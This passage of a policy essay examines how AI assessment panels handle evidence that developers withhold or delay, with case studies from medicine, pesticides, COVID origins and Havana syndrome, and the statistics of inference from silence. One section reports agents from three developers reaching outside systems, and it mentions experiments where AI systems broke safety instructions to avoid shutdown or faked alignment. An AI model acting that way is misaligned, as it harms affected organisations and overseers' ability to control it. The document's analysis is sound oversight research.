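One way to tell withheld evidence from delayed evidence is to ask whether somebody could supply it today by releasing a document. A developer could do this with its tests of an unreleased model, but nobody could do it for AI's effect on whole economies.

Some of the gaps that the panel lists are of both kinds. The panel writes that AI is increasing the consumption of energy and water, and that standardised measurement and reporting are lacking. Agreeing on a standard would take time, but much of this gap comes from withholding, since a company that trains a model can find out how much electricity the training used. Three of the index's indicators cover such figures on energy, carbon emissions and water. AI21 Labs supplied an estimate of its energy use in 2024, of between 570,000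 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours.

The panel's list does not separate evidence that is delayed from evidence that is withheld. The distinction would help readers because governments can respond to delay by paying for research and to withholding by requiring disclosure.

A developer may work with a model for months before selling it, and most outside research can begin only after the release. By the time independent results appear, the company may already be using the successor. A faster panel would shorten the last part of this delay, but not the months before release.

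### Three sets of incidents before the UN panel's report

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Press reports have since described incidents at three developers in which AI agents had reached systems outside the company before that date. None of these incidents appears in the report.

| Developer | When it happened, according to press reports | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
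| Anthropic | From April 2026, during tests | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google | May 2026 | September, when Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI | 18 June 2026, on an Australian government portal | September, when OpenAI disclosed it |

The Anthropic and Google incidents happened during the period the report covers, so the panel could have discussed them if the companies had announced them by the end of May. The OpenAI incident happened 13 days before publication, after the period the report's figures cover, so even an immediate announcement might have come too late for the panel to include it.

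OpenAI could not have disclosed the incident on 1 July because it reportedly learned of it only in August. The traces already existed in July, but the company had not recognised them, so the evidence was not withheld in the ordinary sense. Better monitoring would have helped then, but a stricter duty to disclose would not. Between August and September, the information was withheld in the ordinary sense.

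It matters when a developer learned of an incident, as well as when it happened and when the public heard of it, because the interval between discovery and disclosure shows how long the company kept it from the public. A delay of some weeks can be justified, since the company has to warn the owner of the affected system, close the route the agent took and find out what happened, and an early announcement might help someone else copy what the agent did. These reasons become less convincing as the months pass.

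The laws described above would probably not have informed the panel. Under SB 53 the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the report is confidential. The act also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering mainly events that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent's intrusion into a stranger's system might not qualify if nobody was hurt. The UN panel also mentions the incident databases of the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but databases compiled from public sources can't include incidents that nobody has made public.

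The panel's executive summary makes several statements about agents that break instructions. The first, that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey, was correct. The incidents would have added little to it, because the claim is about the absence of a proof and would be true even if no agent had ever misbehaved.

The panel then writes that "evidence is accumulating" of cases in which agents already violate instructions. This claim also held up, and it would have gained the most from knowledge of the incidents. A panel that knew of them could have written that agents from three leading developers had reached outside systems within about three months, and that one of these systems belonged to a government. But the incidents are firmer evidence that developers failed to contain their agents than that the agents broke instructions. Whether a case counts as a violation depends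 on what the agent had been told, and an agent can reach an outside system without disobeying anybody, for example if the people who set up a test give it a wider connection than they intended.

The panel's example is laboratory experiments in which AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's incidents don't bear on this finding, since reaching an outside system is a different kind of behaviour. But a government official who read the summary in July could reasonably have concluded that trouble with agents was still mostly confined to experiments. The panel did not say so, and judging by the public evidence, it had no real-world case from a leading developer to cite alongside the experiments. Anthropic's incidents make the distinction between experiments and real-world cases less useful, because they happened during tests and still affected outside organisations.

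The last of these statements is that similar behaviour "may pose challenges" to methods of evaluation and oversight. The panel could have dropped the "may", because if OpenAI learned in August about something an agent did on 18 June, its oversight had missed it for at least six weeks. Elsewhere the panel attributes weak oversight to sophisticated failures, such as models pretending to share their trainers' aims or recognising that they are in a test. It could have added the simpler failure of a company not noticing for weeks what its agent had done.

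None of the summary's statements about agents turned out to be false, which reflects well on the panel's caution. But this is a modest test, because "Evidence is accumulating" would have been true after one new case or a hundred. Governments could learn little from that wording about the scale of the problem.

The incidents also would not have shown how often agents reach systems they shouldn't. To estimate that, a panel needs to know how many agents were running, for how long and with what access. Those numbers are in the developers' logs, and Wan and colleagues found that usage is one of the subjects companies are most opaque about. The public incidents may also be unrepresentative of those that did not become public. With incidents from three developers and no total to compare them with, the panel could have said that agents do reach such systems, but not how often.

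## How missing evidence changed the conclusions of earlier panels

Panels in other fields faced missing evidence long before anyone assessed AI. In medicine, some of the missing results later became public, so readers can compare reviewers' conclusions with and without them. In other cases the evidence is still missing, and readers can only judge how carefully the panel worded its conclusion.

### Glyphosate

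Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined that it was not likely to cause cancer in humans, and the European Union's food safety regulator reached a similar conclusion.

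The two bodies disagreed partly because they had read different evidence. A manufacturer that wants approval for a pesticide has to test it and send regulators the full reports, most of which it never publishes. The cancer agency's rule against unpublished studies kept its experts from using these reports. According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a 2017 defence of the EU's assessment, both sides read the same published research on people exposed to the weedkiller. For experiments on mice and rats, the EU had the companies' full reports and a larger set of studies. The agency had only the results that the EPA and an expert meeting of two UN bodies had summarised in public documents.

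In 2019, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the tests the EPA and the cancer agency had used to assess genotoxicity, meaning damage to a cell's genetic material, which is one way a chemical can cause cancer. Most of the tests in the EPA's tables were unpublished ones commissioned by companies, and about 1% of these were positive. The cancer agency relied mostly on published tests, and 83 of the 118 published tests (70%) were positive. A later commentary, *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, also reports that about 1% of the industry tests regulators used in the latest round of approvals in the United States and the EU were positive.

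Anyone who read only one of these collections would have had little reason to doubt the answer, but neither was a neutral sample. A company hopes its product will pass and chooses the laboratory that tests it. University scientists can publish a finding of DNA damage but may not bother to write up a study that finds none.

Benbrook's count also has weaknesses. It gives every test the same weight, although company laboratories often repeated the same standard tests on pure glyphosate, so many of the negatives may amount to one result obtained repeatedly. Many of the published experiments used commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. For example, *Genotoxic activity of glyphosate and co-formulants in glyphosate-based herbicides* cites experiments in which Roundup damaged the DNA of European eels. Benbrook himself gave this difference as one reason for the split. The two collections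 therefore partly tested different things, one glyphosate itself and the other the products that farmers spray. Benbrook had also worked as an expert witness for people suing the manufacturer.

Regulators prefer the companies' tests because laboratories run them under Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on how to carry out and record an experiment. The commentary calls this preference a bias, because regulators give little weight to sound studies that don't follow the rules. Good records make careless or dishonest work easier to detect, but they don't show that the laboratory chose the most revealing test.

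The missing reports can't explain the whole disagreement. Participants in a workshop described in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* concluded that it came more from how each body judged the animal experiments. Researchers usually look for an increase in tumours both by comparing each dosed group with the undosed animals (a pairwise comparison) and by checking whether tumours become more common as the dose rises (a trend test). The American and European regulators discounted some positive trends partly because the pairwise comparisons were not significant. Under the EPA's own guidelines, a significant result from either test is enough to rule out chance, and requiring both makes a real effect easier to miss. The EU's defenders replied that the tumours were inconsistent between sexes and between studies, and appeared at very high doses.

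So the cancer agency's experts might have reached the same verdict even if they had seen the full reports, and it is still unclear which side was wrong. Even so, the classification prompted tens of thousands of Americans with cancer to sue the manufacturer, Monsanto. Its new owner, Bayer, agreed in 2020 to pay around $10 billion to settle most of the claims. The EU kept the product on the market and in 2023 renewed its approval for ten years.

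An AI panel could run into the same split if it compared a developer's tests of a model with university experiments on the finished product. It would have to find out whether both groups had tested the same thing before treating their results as contradictory.

### Antidepressant trials

Nobody has a complete list of the glyphosate tests that laboratories have run, so nobody can say how far each collection differed from the full set. Such a list exists for antidepressants because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own record of the trials that companies run to get a drug approved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 trials from this record, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each one.

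| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published with the same result | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs' effect was also 32% larger when calculated from the published articles than from all the FDA's data, and the excess ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the disappointing trials or journals had rejected them.

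Unpublished trials were only part of the problem. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the same data down by drug. For bupropion, two thirds of the trials had no published results. For fluoxetine, better known as Prozac, every trial had published results, but the effect was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. Some of the exaggeration therefore came from the way the articles reported the trials, and a panel that had the published results of every trial would still have overestimated the drug's effect.

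The usual check for missing studies would not have helped either. Statisticians draw a chart called a funnel plot to see whether small trials show larger benefits than big ones, as expected when small, disappointing trials go unpublished. The published antidepressant trials showed no such pattern for any of the 12 drugs, so a panel could have run the check, seen nothing wrong and become more confident in an inflated figure.

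A panel that saw only the published trials of antidepressants would still have been right that the drugs work. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, a 2018 analysis of 522 trials, included the unpublished trials that could be found, and it showed that all 21 drugs worked better than a placebo, though the effects were mostly modest. But selective publication had distorted the size of the benefit, which matters to a patient deciding whether the side effects are worth it.

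### Oseltamivir

In the 2000s, governments stockpiled the influenza drug oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, for use in a pandemic. Britain alone spent more than £400 million. The case for the stockpiles depended on the claim that the drug prevented serious complications and kept people out of hospital, because shortening a week's illness by a few hours would hardly have justified the expense.

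Much of the support for this claim came from a 2003 article by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, some of them Roche employees. They pooled ten of the company's trials and reported that 1.7% of patients on a placebo were hospitalized, compared with 0.7% of those on oseltamivir, a reduction of 59%. The groups had 1,063 and 1,350 patients, so roughly 18 patients on the placebo and 9 on oseltamivir were hospitalized. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in a journal.

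Reviewers at Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, relied on this article in 2006 when they concluded that oseltamivir reduced complications. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, asked how they could vouch for eight trials they had never read. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered it under a confidentiality agreement that would itself have been secret, and the reviewers refused to sign. In their update that year they left out the unpublished trials and withdrew their claim about complications. The question was still contested in 2013, when *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors*, by Michiels, Van Puyenbroeck and colleagues, compared the existing reviews of oseltamivir and related drugs.

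Roche gave way in 2013 and released its full clinical study reports, which can run to thousands of pages for a single trial. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) based their new Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on these reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. They found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Among treated adults, the difference between oseltamivir and placebo was 0.15 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty of almost one point in either direction. The drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but also caused nausea and vomiting.

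Critics objected that Jefferson and colleagues had counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out to have some other illness. Oseltamivir, an influenza drug, could not help those people, so including them would dilute any benefit. The reviewers included them partly because doctors usually prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has influenza. Signs also suggested that oseltamivir lowered the antibody levels that the trials used to confirm an infection, which would mean that the "infected" patients in the two groups were not comparable.

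In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, funded by Roche, pooled nine trials and analysed patients with confirmed influenza separately. Their figures for hospital admission were 0.6% on the drug and 1.7% on the placebo, close to Kaiser's. *Clinicians’ attitude towards a placebo-controlled randomised clinical trial* reports general agreement that the drugs shorten symptoms by several hours, but the two groups explain this differently. The Cochrane group suggested that oseltamivir had no specific action against the virus, whereas the Roche-funded group found a benefit only in patients who had influenza.

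More trials have since weakened the critics' case. In *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023) combined 15 trials with 6,166 patients, all with confirmed influenza, as the critics preferred. They still found no link between the drug and fewer first hospital admissions. The results for high-risk patients were very uncertain, and they called for a larger trial.

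The full reports removed the grounds for confidently claiming that oseltamivir keeps patients out of hospital, a claim on which governments had already spent large sums. They did not disprove it, because so few patients in the trials were admitted to hospital that even complete data could not settle the question. Policy changed less than the evidence did. Penttinen and Catchpole (2016), in *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*, noted that authorities in Europe still generally recommended these drugs for patients ill enough to need hospital treatment, though only a minority of countries recommended them for high-risk patients at home.

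Kaiser's article had been peer reviewed, but a journal's reviewers normally read the manuscript, not the trial reports behind it. Peer review would therefore do little to help a panel that relied on a developer's summary of its own safety tests. Reviewers could criticise the summary's reasoning but would know no more than the panel about the tests it left out.

### The origin of COVID-19

Cochrane's reviewers eventually got the documents they were missing, but WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens is still missing evidence. WHO set up this group of 27 independent experts in November 2021 and asked it, among other things, to assess how the virus that causes COVID-19 first reached people.

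The group had broad freedom to choose its evidence. Its members relied mainly on peer-reviewed articles but also considered preprints, unpublished findings, intelligence reports and conversations with journalists who had worked in China. They held 52 meetings but had no access to original raw data from any source, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

According to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), WHO had asked China on the group's behalf for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information on work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. WHO also asked for the health records of laboratory staff. It approached Germany and the United States too, partly to obtain the data behind government reports on the virus's origin. When the group finished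 its work, it still lacked much of this information.

The members considered four explanations and worded their conclusion on each one differently. They could test the idea that scientists had deliberately engineered the virus, because its genome is public. They found that the relevant features also arise naturally in coronaviruses and that the evidence did not favour engineering. They found no support, beyond what they had weighed in 2022, for the idea that the virus arrived in Wuhan on imported frozen food. They judged that the available scientific data best supported natural transmission from animals, although they could not say when, where or how it had happened.

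The remaining explanation was an accident during research, either in a laboratory or in the field. The members wrote that they could not assess this hypothesis, which could "not be ruled out, nor can it be proven until more information is provided". This wording distinguishes an explanation they had been unable to examine from one they had examined and found unsupported. Writing "there is no evidence of a laboratory accident" would have been narrowly accurate, but readers would probably have assumed that somebody had looked for some.

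An earlier team, the joint mission that WHO and China sent to Wuhan in early 2021, had been less careful. Its members called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" and introduction through frozen food "possible". They had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology but had not audited any laboratory. According to Fortune (2021), WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not believe the assessment had been extensive enough. The United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries also criticised it. The two teams lacked much of the same evidence about the laboratories, but the joint mission judged a laboratory origin improbable without having tested the hypothesis.

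Even the advisory group's careful conclusion, that animal transmission is the best supported hypothesis, depends on which evidence is available. Scientists can study animal transmission in published genomes, market samples and bat viruses, while most of the evidence for a laboratory origin would be in laboratory records. The literature would probably contain more support for animal transmission whichever explanation was true. The members limited their claim to the available data, so "best supported" does not mean "most likely".

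Some of the published evidence about animals may also be skewed. Of the 174 earliest known cases, about a third were linked to the Huanan seafood market, and 45% had no history of visiting any market. An early definition of the disease counted a link to the Huanan market towards a diagnosis, which would have made patients with that link easier to find. But the early cases clustered around the market even when researchers left out everybody with a known link to it. The members accepted that the market played a significant role in the early spread but did not conclude that the first infection happened there.

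Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) described widespread criticism that the report broke no new ground, and attributed this largely to the data that China never provided. Responding to such criticism, 23 of the panel's members repeated in Nature's *COVID's origins* that there could be no certainty without more data. They were right to leave the question open, but this lets the government holding the records keep it open for as long as it likes. China's silence is hard to interpret as a sign of a laboratory accident in particular, because the government also froze domestic work on tracing the virus, according to an Associated Press investigation cited by Global News.

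Three of the 27 members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth, Carlos Morel, resigned two weeks before the report was published. A refusal to share evidence can therefore divide a panel as well as limit what it can conclude. The UN's AI panel might come under similar strain if it had to state publicly that the government of a member's country had withheld results.

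### Illness among embassy staff

In late 2016, staff at the US embassy in Havana began to report a strange illness. Many suddenly heard a loud noise and felt pressure or pain in the head, and some suffered for years from dizziness, headaches and poor memory. Colleagues at the consulate in Guangzhou, China, reported similar symptoms from 2017. The State Department asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for independent guidance, and a committee of 19 experts wrote *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families* (2020) in response.

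The committee had little access to the evidence. Its chair, David Relman, wrote that much of the detail and many of the earlier investigations were unavailable because they were classified or restricted by other rules, such as those on medical privacy. The clinics that had examined the patients presented only group totals, so the members could not match a patient's symptoms with that patient's test results or tell how many patients appeared in more than one clinic's figures. They spoke to eight patients themselves. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had the authority to link the records, had written a report on the Havana cases, but the committee received it only two weeks before its last meeting. The committee found the information on the patients from China too sparse to support any substantive conclusion.

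The members considered four possible causes. They thought insecticides were unlikely because they saw no convincing evidence of heavy exposure. They thought Zika, which was spreading in Cuba at the time, was highly unlikely. Psychological and social factors might have contributed to the lasting symptoms but were hard to reconcile with the sudden onset. This left directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy, meaning bursts of radio waves or microwaves aimed at a person.

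Several details pointed to directed energy. Many patients had felt that the noise came from a particular direction, and some said that it stopped when they walked into another room, which suggested something that could pass through windows but not walls. The scientist Alan Frey had shown in 1961 that pulses of radio energy can make people hear sounds, and subjects in his later experiments described clicking and buzzing inside the head and a feeling of pressure. The committee concluded that directed energy was "the most plausible mechanism in explaining these cases among those that the committee considered", particularly for patients with the sudden early symptoms.

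The last six words of that conclusion are an important qualification, because the best of four explanations can still be improbable, and a list drawn up without the decisive evidence may not include the right one. The committee's argument also rested on a resemblance between the patients' symptoms and known effects of radio energy. Nobody had shown the members a device or a measurement of radio waves at the time of an attack, and they wrote that they could not assess where such energy might have come from. Not every patient had the distinctive symptoms. The CDC reviewed 95 records and found 15 that met its definition of a presumptive case and 31 possible cases.

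Some of the evidence the committee lacked might have changed its ranking. In a 2019 internal report, the Federal Bureau of Investigation described the cases as a possible result of "social contagion", in which symptoms spread through a group by suggestion. According to The New York Times' *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026), this report came to light only in 2024. If the members had read it, they might have given more weight to psychological causes. Evidence that a foreign state had a directed-energy weapon near the embassy would have strengthened the case for that explanation. The members could not tell from the published material which kind of evidence was in the files, and Relman recommended that experts with security clearances carry out a follow-up study.

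People with access to secret information later studied the cases and disagreed. In 2022, a panel of experts convened by the intelligence agencies called pulsed microwaves the most plausible mechanism for one type of case, according to *Much Awaited Memo from Tulsi Gabbard, But No New IC Assessment*, a blog by an advocate for the patients (lenbermd, 2026). In 2023, however, the agencies themselves could not link any case to a foreign adversary and considered a targeted campaign unlikely, according to *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (Lillis, 2026). In January 2025 they judged it very unlikely that a foreign actor had caused the symptoms, though an official added that they could not rule this out for a small number of cases.

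These views can be compatible, because the expert panel judged which mechanism fitted the symptoms, while the agencies mostly judged whether an enemy had been involved. A committee that sees only the medical evidence can't weigh the two findings together. Even strong medical evidence for radio waves would be less convincing if the agencies had searched thoroughly for an attacker and found none.

It is now uncertain whether the analysts searched thoroughly. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, withdrew the assessments of 2023 and 2025. Lillis reported that a memo from Gabbard's office accused the analysts of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative views, relying on an ethically flawed medical study and limiting the collection of intelligence to protect their position. The accusations may or may not be fair, since Gabbard had made the subject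 a priority and the public can't check the memo or the assessments. If they are fair, analysts with clearances relied on selected evidence, like a reader of medical journals who sees only the favourable trials, except that the selection happened inside the government.

No replacement followed the withdrawal. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the government still had a task force working on the illnesses, and that the task force included a company that tracks the movements of mobile phones. Location data might show whether a suspected attacker had been near a patient, which the 2020 committee had no way to investigate.

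## What a panel can infer from silence and from selected results

The experts who studied the embassy illnesses had to write their own wording for how far the classified files might change their conclusion. The IPCC's standard vocabulary for certainty has no term for evidence that exists but that the authors have not seen. A panel that cannot see the evidence can still ask why the holder of a result has kept quiet, and how the holder chose which results to publish. Economists and statisticians have worked out what can be inferred from the answers.

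### How panels express certainty

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the IPCC's terms "confidence" and "likelihood" in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, after the panel's working groups had applied earlier scales inconsistently. Confidence is a judgement in words about whether a finding is valid, while likelihood is a probability.

Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with stronger evidence and greater agreement, but no formula connects the ratings to the levels, so two teams could assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors give only the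 two ratings. They also have to describe in the chapter how they weighed the evidence, which Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account.

Confidence is not a probability, and "high confidence" does not mean an 80% chance of being right. For probabilities the authors use these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
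| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. Authors should normally have high or very high confidence in a finding before they attach a likelihood to it, and they may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They could use the phrase for a fair coin, which has a known and even chance of landing heads, but not for a safety test whose result they have never seen.

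Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve findings of low and very low confidence for areas of major concern. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) cites an analysis by Janzwood, which found that IPCC authors have widely adopted the confidence scale but that final reports largely leave out statements of very low confidence. When an IPCC report omits a subject, a reader may therefore be unable to tell whether its authors found only weak evidence or never looked.

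The two AI panels use ordinary words to express confidence and likelihood. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no scale for either, and the introduction to the 2026 International AI Safety Report doesn't define one. Bengio and colleagues expect that general-purpose AI "will likely automate" a wide range of cognitive tasks, but a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and "may" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

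This vagueness is partly deliberate. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) often offered no confident view because scientists had not reached a consensus. The first full edition from the UK government reported that some experts thought severe risks were decades away and others expected them within a few years. A single probability would have hidden that split. But the panels could give probabilities for narrower claims, and without any scale a government can't tell whether the writers became more worried between one edition and the next.

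*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a scheme for AI developers that resembles the IPCC's. It covers safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given step, and recommends a diagram showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a number for overall confidence. The number makes the claim easier to check later, but none of the four entries shows how much evidence the assessor did not see.

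### Evidence that the grid leaves out

Suppose independent laboratories have published twenty good experiments, all showing that current models can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Under the IPCC's guidance, a panel would rate the evidence as robust and agreement as high, so it may express high confidence. The panel then learns that three developers have run two hundred similar tests on newer models and published none of them. Neither rating has to change, because the panel judges the type, amount, quality and consistency of only the evidence it has.

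A panel could lower its rating to "limited evidence" when results may have been withheld, but the same phrase describes a question that few people have studied. Governments need to know which is the case, because they would fund research on an unstudied question but ask for documents if results had been withheld.

A holder that publishes only its favourable results can even raise the rating, because those results agree with one another, as the published antidepressant trials did, and consistent evidence rates higher on the grid. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that evidence is generally most robust when it comes from several independent lines. This standard gives some protection, but it fails when most of the lines depend on the same few companies.

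Other parts of the guidance are more relevant. They tell authors to consider all plausible sources of uncertainty, and warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of a system. They also tell authors to rate a conditional finding separately from the condition it depends on. Authors could therefore express high confidence that, if the unpublished tests resemble the published ones, models can't carry out the attack, and give no rating to the condition.

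In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues state that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. They also report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. Because they relied on published evidence, their statement covers the internal systems only as far as the developers had described them. With this method, they would have written a conditional sentence that made this limit clear to governments.

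### Why silence can mean bad news

A panel may be able to learn something from the absence of a result. Economists study this kind of inference for hard information, such as audited accounts, which the holder can disclose or withhold but cannot falsify.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result in 1981. In one application in Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. Suppose that second-hand cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and that every seller can show, at no cost, a certificate proving his car's score. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's car was average, every seller with a score above 50 would show his certificate. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers' cars all scored below 50, and would expect 25 on average. Sellers with scores between 25 and 50 would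 now do better by showing their certificates too, so the expected score of a silent seller's car would fall to 12.5. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing his certificate.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that this reasoning weakens when the audience isn't sure that the holder has any evidence. Suppose half of the sellers have no certificate because nobody has inspected their cars. Buyers can't assume the worst of a silent seller, because he may not know his car's score. With these numbers, inspected sellers with scores below about 41 gain by staying silent and passing for uninspected ones. Even if only one seller in ten has no certificate, inspected sellers with scores below about 24 still benefit from silence.

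A developer may withhold even a reassuring result from a test of a dangerous capability, because publishing the details could help attackers or competitors. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons, including intellectual property and security, to limit what they disclose about their training data, but add that secrecy can also conceal problems such as the use of unlicensed material.

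### How much a silence reveals

The strength of the inference depends on how often good results also stay secret. Suppose that a safety test has a good result with probability 0.8, that developers never publish bad results, and that they keep a good result secret with probability *s*. If a panel knows that the test took place but sees no result, the chance that the silence hides a bad one is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*s*).

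The table shows this for a hundred tested systems, of which twenty have a bad result.

| *s*, the chance that a good result stays secret | Systems with no published result | Chance that silence hides a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 92 | 22% |
| 1 | 100 | 20% |

When *s* is 0, the holders of good results always publish, as in the theory of Grossman and Milgrom, so the panel can conclude from silence that the result was bad. When *s* is 0.5, forty good results and all twenty bad ones go unpublished, so only a third of the silent systems have a bad result. When *s* is 1, the chance of a bad result remains at the panel's initial estimate of 20%. A wholly secret project publishes nothing whatever its tests show, so the panel can't infer anything about the results from its silence.

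The assumption that 20% of results are bad matters as much as *s*. If half of all results were bad and *s* were 0.5, silence would mean a 67% chance of a bad result. A panel can't estimate the share of bad results from the published ones, because in this example every published result is good.

Developers sometimes publish bad results, such as the 2025 tests that could not rule out a model helping with biological weapons. If they kept half of their good results and half of their bad results secret, the chance that a silence hid a bad result would again be 20%. A panel can learn about a result from silence only if the holder withholds good and bad results at different rates, and knowing how secretive the holder is overall is not enough to tell whether it does so.

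A panel also has to know which results the holder regards as good, because the theory assumes that the audience knows what the holder wants it to believe. A model that finds security flaws in widely used software is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it is also an impressive product, and Anthropic published examples of what Claude Mythos Preview had found. If another developer ran similar tests and said nothing, its model might have done badly, which would be reassuring. A government might hide a strong result to surprise its rivals, or a weak one to deter them.

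Dye's point applies where the developer may not have run the test. A developer that expects a bad result can avoid the test and then truthfully state that it has no evidence of danger. Asking every developer whether it ran a particular test would make this much harder to hide, and the answers would reveal little to attackers. But a developer may not know of a problem that its monitoring missed, as OpenAI's monitoring reportedly did in June 2026.

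A panel can therefore learn most from silence when a developer departs from its own habit. If a company reported the same test for its last five models and leaves it out for the sixth, *s* is probably low and the panel has reason to ask why. If no company has ever reported a certain kind of test, its absence means little. This is true of most information about models that companies use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose such models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance, especially where the models carry out AI research or help to evaluate and train other models. The proposal is meant to help policymakers assess risks, but it would also help a panel, because once most companies reported on these subjects, a gap in one company's report would stand out.

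How a panel treats silence affects how much companies disclose. In the car example, sellers speak only because buyers think worse of those who don't. If a panel treats every missing result as neutral, developers lose this reason to publish. Developers' low scores on the transparency index suggest that their audiences don't penalise silence much, or that disclosure has drawbacks for them. But a panel that drew conclusions from silence would misjudge companies with innocent reasons for it, and 40 members might struggle to agree on an accusation that nobody could document. They could more easily publish a list of the tests they asked about, with each developer's answer, and leave governments to judge the gaps.

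### Ten passes out of how many?

Even when a developer publishes results, it may stay silent about the tests that went badly. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the published results support a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

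Suppose a safe system passes any test with probability 0.9, an unsafe one passes with probability 0.5, and the tests are independent. A developer chooses ten tests in advance, runs them and reports ten passes. A safe system would pass all ten about 35% of the time, and an unsafe one about 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9¹⁰ divided by 0.5¹⁰, or about 357. A panel that started with even odds would then be 99.7% sure the system was safe.

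If the developer instead runs twenty tests and publishes ten passes without mentioning the other ten tests, the panel reads the same report. But the developer could have written that report whenever the system passed at least ten of the twenty tests. A safe system nearly always does, and an unsafe one does 59% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7, and the panel's probability that the system is safe rises only from 50% to 63%.

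| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least ten | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 357 | 99.7% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 46 | 97.9% |
| 15 | 15.1% | 6.6 | 86.9% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 1.7 | 63.0% |
| 30 | 97.9% | 1.0 | 50.5% |

Two hidden tests weaken the report only slightly, but twenty make it almost worthless. A panel that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't tell which row applies, however carefully it reads the ten results.

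The figures are based on the assumption that the developer would publish ten passes even if it had more, perhaps because its reports always cover ten tests. If the developer could publish as many as it liked, the panel should also ask why it stopped at ten. A safe system would pass eighteen of twenty tests on average, and its developer would want to show all eighteen. If the panel knew that the system had failed the other ten tests, the complete record would favour the system being unsafe over safe by about 27,000 to 1.

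### Testing the assumptions

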